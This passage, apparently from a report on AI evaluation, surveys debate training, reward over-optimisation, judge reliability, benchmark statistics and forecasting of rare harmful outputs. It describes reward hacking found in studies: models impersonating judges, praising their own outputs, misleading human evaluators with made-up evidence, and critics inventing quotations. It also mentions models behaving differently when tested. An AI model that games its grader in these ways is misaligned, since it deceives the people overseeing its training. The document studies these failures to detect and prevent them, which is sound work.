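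Zhang and colleagues tested their procedure on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, with a second model in place of the human reviewer. Answers that the reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the other model was told to defend a wrong answer, the reviewer rejected most answers. Neither result shows that errors stay within the limits the theorem requires.

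The assumptions about the debaters have had less testing. Irving says in the discussion of prover-estimator debate that the two models need similar abilities and that the estimator must know what the prover knows. Otherwise a stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't answer. Using two copies of one model should help, but training may still not reach the equilibrium that the theorem describes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* points out that debaters might fail to explore some strategies during training. If neither copy tries an honest argument that would win, neither can learn to use it. Brown-Cohen and Irving said in 2025 that the biggest practical task was to design a training setup that could test the theory's predictions.

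## Training against a checker without teaching the model to fool it

Training changes the outputs that a checker sees, so an error rate measured beforehand may not hold afterwards. Suppose the company trains a model to write its reports, using a judge that grades 95% of them correctly. The judge approves any report that says an outside engineer has verified the savings, even if this is false. One report in 1,000 makes this claim falsely, so a test on 500 random reports has about a 61% chance of including no such report. But reports with the false claim get more reward, so training makes them more common. If each round of training doubled the odds of a report containing the false claim, about half of all reports would contain it after ten rounds.

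Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher score from the checker still goes with better work.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the ground truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and scored its answers with the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

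They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same outputs. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score R follows these curves:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The constant α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's mistakes erode it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

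Larger reward models and more training comparisons both improved gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, so a developer can't use these curves to calculate how many labels would make a given amount of training safe.

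Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, still followed the same curve as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### Models that became more convincing

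Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the same thing happens when people do the final checking. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

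The false-positive rates in the table are the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
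| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models supported wrong answers with more believable made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they had not become careless.

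When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly caught a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with the flawed reward. A detector that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that training produces by accident.

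The experiment shows that people can share the weaknesses of a reward designed to imitate their judgment. It does not give a rate for today's models, because it used models with about 7 billion parameters and gave the evaluators little time.

### Debate training at Google DeepMind

In the debates described so far, a critic mostly helped a judge assess finished work. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) instead trained the debaters themselves, using reading-comprehension questions. Training models to win debates made judges more accurate, but training them to persuade judges without an opponent did not. The debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment did not test whether debate improves the answers a model gives when none is assigned.

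Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. They used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and kept it fixed throughout training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out validation problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

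In the debate version, the model wrote a solution as the solver, then critiqued it as the critic, under different instructions. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's was one minus that share, so six votes in favour gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both rewards updated the same model. The baseline was RLAIF with the same judge and no critic. The researchers used the answer key only to measure results, except in a separate RLVR run that used it as the reward.

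Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's MCC, which measures how well its verdicts matched the answer key, declined steadily. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 72.63% without a critic, 74.74% with one and 77.30% with RLVR. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the baseline and training on ground truth that a method closes:

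PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

The 45% is a share of a small gap, so small errors change it a lot. If debate's true peak were 73.69%, the lower end of its reported interval, the PGR would be 23%. The RLVR figure comes from a single run. The analysis also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

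The lasting accuracy is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and would probably train the baseline for too long.

In the transcripts, by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline model's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers trained with a critic did not develop these tricks, but they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

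The critic pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it earned reward only when the judge voted against the solution. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this behavior because developers would use only the solver's first answer after training. On this view, even a critic that lies is acceptable as long as the solver's answers improve.

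### Limits on the critic and help for a weak judge

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs with no limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The main runs used limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. Results were similar across the three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

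Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. A word limit is a crude restraint, because 150 words may be enough to point out a wrong sum but too few to explain why the cooling report's two assumptions conflict.

In another experiment, they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge's verdicts were least reliable without a critic, more reliable with a critique, and most reliable when the solver could also reply to the critique. With that reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a critique alone. The reply didn't help the standard judge, much as rebuttals hadn't helped in Elasky and colleagues' tests on finished answers.

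The extra round did not make the debaters more honest. With the weak judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver's replies used capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a reply.

Two simpler defences failed. Reward hacking appeared sooner than in the baseline when the judge picked the better of two solutions, and accuracy peaked lower and fell faster when the solver had to write short numbered steps. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, which suggests that the critic has to keep learning as the solver changes. But Kenton and colleagues cite Gould and others (2026), who found that adding a critic helped and that optimising it made little further difference. Gould and others selected the best of several attempts instead of training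 a model, so the two results are hard to compare.

### When the critic exploited the judge

Wells and others (2026) used a similar design, also with mathematics problems and a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with harsh, baseless objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

These results are compatible because the solver can learn as long as correct answers earn more reward than wrong ones on average. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn four times as much reward on average, so training still favours them, but the judge's verdicts are nearly useless for deciding which solutions to accept.

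Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to task difficulty. Wells and others used easier problems. Their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of them, and the judging was easy too. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and others to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic that mostly sees correct solutions has few real faults to report, so false objections may be its best way to win.

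The length of the critiques may matter as much. A turn of 768 tokens allows more than 500 words, several times the longest critique in the DeepMind runs. In those runs, the critic also came to dominate once the length limit was removed. The models, judges and training methods also differed, and neither team changed these one at a time. The most likely interpretation is that debate training can improve a solver under both setups, but keeping the judge accurate requires careful limits on the critic.

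### Training for answers that are easy to check

Debate training leaves the judge unchanged. A prover-verifier game trains the checker too. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had a large model, the prover, solve school mathematics problems for a small one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct from incorrect solutions, including those the prover had written in earlier rounds.
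2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that were incorrect and convincing.

A round ended when the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful role's right ones. Those wrong solutions then became training examples for the next verifier.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a weakness. From the second round onwards, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted every attack for 8,000 steps. The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check. In later rounds, contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them more accurately and quickly. But when the researchers rewarded only correctness, the solutions became so hard to follow that contractors judged them less accurately than before training.

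*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that this clarity lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, to 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The paper proposes training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. In its experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while the paper's version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%. The models were small and old, and no people tested whether the rewritten solutions were easier to check.

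The game also depends on the size of the verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the two had equal compute, the verifier did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. Both versions of the game need correct answers for training, so neither solves the problem for work that nobody can grade.

### Changing the reward during training

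A developer can also respond to tricks as they appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a second language model reads highly rewarded outputs and looks for emerging patterns of reward hacking. It writes a rule for each pattern, and a judge penalises outputs that match the current rules. With the false engineer's claim, for example, the second model might detect the phrase in a growing number of outputs and add a penalty for unsupported claims of verification. If it failed to detect the trick, as the judge did, it would not add a penalty.

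A fixed rule can supply part of the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training models to predict what an agent will observe after an action. A model learned to get higher scores from its judge by praising its own predictions, so a rule-based verifier supplied part of the reward by checking whether the prediction was right. Praise could not affect that check. This works only for the parts of a task that a program can check.

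Each change to a judge needs testing on cases other than those that led to it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge until it matched human labels on 80% of a 15-case subset. On the full set of 54, it matched only 51.9%. An automatic optimiser also found which keywords earned higher scores from the judge. It rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with those keywords, which raised the score but added no meaning.

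### Stopping early and holding back a checker

A common precaution is a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, but they warned that this result might depend on their settings. Stopping early limits the damage, but the developer has to know when to stop.

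The company could save copies of the model during training, have experts review fresh reports from each, and keep the copy that did best. If experts approve 75% of 200 reports from one copy, the standard error is about 3 points, so the review would reveal a collapse in the approval rate but could easily miss a two-point decline.

Testing the model on new questions with the same judge is not enough to rule out that it has learned to fool that judge. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that rewards rose on held-out questions as well as on training questions, but leaves open how reliable the judge was. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller gap between training and validation rewards with a model as judge than with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They suggest that a trick that fools a judge carries over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. A small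 gap can therefore be a sign that the model has learned such a trick.

A held-back checker is a second checker that scores outputs but never supplies the reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge as the held-back checker for tasks without an answer key. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show both the value and the weakness of this approach in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, used them as the reward, and scored the results with gpt-oss-120b.

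Every judge that scored outputs without reasoning first led to severe reward hacking, which the held-back judge revealed. Larger judges only delayed the hacking, and neither a KL penalty nor detailed rubrics prevented it. A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary outputs was a poor guide to how training against it would turn out. Training against a 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics failed, even though its agreement score was 0.90. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first had a lower agreement score, 0.86, but models trained against it received very high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

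Those high scores were false. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one such model and found that it consistently used a strategy that misled both judges. The strategy also misled a third judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in the creative-writing part of a public benchmark. This small Llama model scored 89.6% there, above Gemini 2.5. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against the strategy did not fix the problem.

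The held-back judge was not independent, because the small judges had learned from its reasoning. A checker that works differently, such as a program that runs code or an expert with the original meter readings, would be better. Developers should use it sparingly, because if they keep changing the training until it gives better scores, they are optimising against it as well.

### Warning signs

Most of these signs appeared before or alongside a clear loss of quality in the experiments above.

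| Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward rises while audited quality stalls or falls | Gao and colleagues' gold scores |
| The judge's verdicts on new outputs match ground truth less often | The falling MCC in Kenton and colleagues' baseline |
| Reviewers accept a larger share of wrong outputs | Wen and colleagues' evaluators |
| A held-back judge's score jumps after slow progress | Liu and colleagues' models, after about 700 to 1,000 steps |
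| Outputs address the judge, praise themselves or repeat stock phrases | Impersonation of the judge in Kenton and colleagues' baseline |
| The critic wins almost every debate | Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit |

The first three signs require ground truth for at least a sample of outputs. A program can monitor the others throughout training, but people need to investigate them before acting on them. For instance, a sudden jump may be a real improvement, and a critic facing a poor solver should win often.

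Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be fooled in the same way as their evaluators. Auditors therefore need more time or better tools than the people whose judgements shaped the reward. For the programming task, they would run the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem, instead of the three to five that evaluators wrote in ten minutes.

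## How many tests are enough

A score from a few hundred tests only estimates how a model would do on other cases of the same kind, even if every test is graded correctly.

### The error bar on a score

Suppose a model answers 340 of 400 questions correctly, or 85%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger set that nobody has written out. The score then estimates the share the model would get right across the whole set. For questions marked right or wrong, with a share p right out of n:

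Standard error = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

For a score of 85% on 400 questions, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the score is 85% plus or minus 3.5 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions.

The formula assumes independent questions. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

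Clustered standard error = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄) × (sⱼ − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by just 10%, so an analyst has to calculate the correction for each test.

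Models also vary from one run to the next. Asking each question K times and averaging the results reduces this part of the error:

Variance of the score = [variance between questions + (average variance within a question) / K] / n

In Miller's example, difficulty is spread evenly from questions the model never gets right to ones it always gets right. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The analyst must average the repeats for each question before calculating the margin of error, because treating 400 questions asked ten times as 4,000 questions would make the margin far too narrow.

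Mistakes like these seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40% to 60%. A reported margin of 3.5 points should then be between 5.8 and 8.8 points.

### Comparing models on the same questions

Suppose a second model gets 324 of the same 400 questions right, or 81%. If the analyst treats the two scores as separate samples, the 4-point difference has a margin of 5.2 points, so it could easily be chance. But both models probably found many of the same questions easy. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each question:

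Standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

Suppose the first model got 31 questions right that the second got wrong, and the second got 15 right that the first got wrong. The correlation between their scores is then 0.6, and the margin of error shrinks to 3.3 points, so the first model is better by between 0.7 and 7.3 points. This calculation requires no more testing, but it does require the results for each question, which published totals leave out.

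The same reasoning gives the number of questions to buy in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

Here v is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single question, about 0.113 for these models. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 990 questions. Miller gets 969 in a similar example and recommends at least 1,000 for new tests, although his formula gives only 727 with the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes.

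Comparing more models produces more false alarms. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 54% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) handles this by fitting a single statistical model to all the scores, which also accounts for any clusters of questions.

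### Wrong answer keys

Adding questions reduces random error but doesn't correct errors in the answer key. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%. With 10,000 questions, the margin of error around that score is only 0.4 points, even though the score is about 5 points too low.

Errors in a benchmark's questions or grading can lower scores substantially. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of leading physics benchmarks. On three that drew their questions from public sources, the auditors attributed 148 of the 152 failures they examined to the benchmark or its grading program, and four to the model. After they removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, average scores rose by 46 points, to between 85% and 95%. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by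 experts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. Part of each increase comes from removing questions, so the old and new scores are for slightly different tests.

Correcting a test can also change which system comes first. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests of writing database queries, in which repairing the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of methods.

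Errors in the answer key don't explain every remaining failure, though. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled parts of 15 benchmarks that models had seemingly solved, and found real model failures among the label errors. An audit should include some answers marked right as well as those marked wrong, because correcting only the apparent failures can only raise the score.

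### Choosing more informative questions

A question that every model gets right does little to separate them, so a developer can save computation by skipping it. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how informative each question is. In its two-parameter form:

Probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination, a, describes how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If a question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of getting it right. The chance is 50% at an ability of 1 and 88% at 2.

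Researchers estimate a and b from the results of many existing models. They then give a new model some of the questions and find the ability that best fits its answers. tinyBenchmarks (2024), an early application of this method to language models, used a fixed set of 100 questions per benchmark.

Adaptive testing chooses the questions as it goes. After each answer, a program updates the ability estimate and picks the unused question with the most information at that ability:

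Information = a² × P × (1 − P)

P is the probability of a correct answer. The question above has an information value of 1 for a model with ability 1, but only 0.07 for a model with ability 3, which would almost certainly answer it correctly.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the formula to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during each model's training. To check whether a score reflected more than performance on one particular test, they used it to predict the model's rank on another benchmark for the same ability. The table shows how many places off the predictions were on average.

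| Method | 10 questions | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, share correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptively chosen questions predicted ranks slightly better than accuracy on 500 random questions did. On MMLU, the method reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of fifty. Most of the improvement in prediction came from estimating ability instead of counting correct answers. Adaptive selection mainly made scores steadier between training checkpoints. The fixed tinyBenchmarks set predicted ranks well, with an average error of 9.8 places, but its scores fluctuated more than those from 100 random questions.

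The program can also stop once its estimate is precise enough. For one model, that took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. Adaptive tests almost never selected a mislabelled MMLU question, while random sets of 100 questions contained 0.75 on average. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination because able models are often marked wrong on them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses fitted parameters to search for such questions, and 95% of the 200 it ranked most suspicious had a wrong or disputable answer key.

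Calibration takes the most work, because many models must first answer every question. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) reduces this work by training one model to predict a question's difficulty from its content and another to write new questions of a chosen difficulty. If the predictions are poor, the new questions will be easier or harder than intended. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies adaptive selection to safety tests.

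### When a new model has different strengths

All these reductions in testing depend on the same questions being hard for the new model as for the older ones. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this assumption often fails for small fixed subsets of questions.

Suppose half of a benchmark is history and half is algebra, and all the calibration models scored lower on algebra. A new model trained heavily on mathematics gets 95% of the algebra right but only 60% of the history, or 77.5% overall. Because the algebra questions are rated as difficult, an adaptive test would give the model more of them after it answered some correctly, and would wrongly estimate that it could answer nearly everything. A single ability number cannot describe this model, but versions with several abilities did worse in Hofmann and colleagues' experiments.

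Adaptive tests have a different problem when the model being tested is stronger than all the calibration models. If none of the calibration models could answer certain questions, the fitted formula gives all those questions the same maximum difficulty. The test soon reaches them and cannot rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the parameters regularly with results from newer models.

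A developer can check for both problems by adding a modest random sample of questions. If the ability estimate implies a score of 95% and the model gets 78 of 100 random questions right, the 17-point gap is far too large to be chance, because the standard error is about 4 points. This check doesn't depend on assumptions about which questions are hard.

### What a clean record allows

A test for rare failures will often find none, and the formula for the standard error then gives zero, which is obviously too confident. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be without making the clean result very surprising. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

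p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it for side effects that do not appear in a small trial. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take three million clean runs.

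Three common complications raise the bound:

- If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound is about 4.7/n, or 1,580 failures in a million.
- If the checker catches only 80% of failures, a clean record allows 1,250 in a million instead of 1,000.
- If the 3,000 runs are 30 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and failure depends entirely on the task, there are only 100 independent tests. The bound is then 3%.

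Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer is unsure whether a model gives harmful replies to one prompt in 100 or to half that many. If the model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public safety test, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are one in 1,000 and half that, the same result lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.3. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even passing 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds.

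Better attacks provide more evidence per attempt. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. Cutting the odds that much with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them if the unsafe model failed on one in 1,000. A high success rate isn't enough, because an attack that works equally often on both models doesn't help the tester tell them apart. To measure the two rates, the tester would need some models already known to be safe and others known to be unsafe.

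### Forecasting the worst prompt

Running each prompt once can also miss failures, because a prompt that looks safe may still have a small but measurable chance of causing one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

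Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to forecast failures that have not yet happened. They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure p for every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
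3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a p of about one in 100 million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If the line stays straight, it halves again with each tenfold increase, so the worst prompt in 10,000 would succeed one time in 100, and the worst in 100,000 one time in ten.

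Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. In most tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful reply, which takes far less computation than sampling many replies. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave a forecast that was too low 72% of the time.

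The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. A smaller experiment sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key terms. In 75% of those cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The highest p is not the only danger. The chance of at least one failure across all the prompts is:

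1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

### When the line breaks

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) studied why such forecasts fail. The forecast can be too high or too low if the highest scores follow a curve instead of a line. A more serious problem arises when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. In one experiment, users tried to extract a password from a model, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts could not predict the effect of the attacks.

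They found the same tendency with real prompts. Using messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts for each substance from one instruction, so those prompts were probably more alike than real users' messages. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were less often too low.

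Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the forecast line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on WildChat. The researchers also checked whether the model had moved its leaks to later in the reply, and found no leaks in 8,064 samples from a trained model. If those samples were independent, then by the rule of three the leak rate could still be nearly 0.04%.

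### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Other methods estimate how often a rare output occurs instead of forecasting the worst prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the token, then gives each one less weight to account for how rarely it would occur naturally. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token, so it can work even when nobody finds a triggering input.

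*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested these methods on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The true values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no input that triggered the event and so estimated zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treated parts of the model's internal activity as independent when they were not.

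The new method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If reaching each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance given the stage before, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance, and a program can estimate each stage's chance from a modest sample. Here, each stage brings the model's internal activity closer to producing the token. The method's estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. Activation extrapolation did better when underestimates counted more, so a developer worried about a catastrophe might still prefer it. All three models had only one to four layers, far fewer than any modern chatbot.

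Angell and colleagues brought importance sampling closer to practical use by estimating how often one prompt produces a harmful reply. They adjusted a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled k replies from it, and corrected for the change:

Estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge calls reply x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that reply, and q(x) is the unsafe version's. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times more likely from the unsafe version than from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

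This method requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give outsiders. Each result also applies only to the exact wording of the prompt. Harmless rewording sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an evaluator has to repeat the estimate for many prompts before the results describe a deployment. The method works by making failures common, which is acceptable when a failure is an offensive paragraph, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

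## Whether test results carry over to real use

Running more tests narrows the margin of error only for cases like those already tested. If experts approve 92% of the reports that a company's AI agents write about cooling systems, checking another 10,000 such reports would show little about how well the agents write about property leases.

A test score can fail to carry over to real use for four reasons, and each needs its own check. The test may measure something other than what users need. Users may bring different tasks from those in the test and word them differently. The model's training data may have included the test. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

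### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch for each issue, and automated tests check whether the patch works. But the maintainers who decide what goes into a project also want code that others can read, document and extend.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two other large projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions in full and found that none could be merged into the project without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, a third of the time the maintainers had needed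 to do the tasks themselves.

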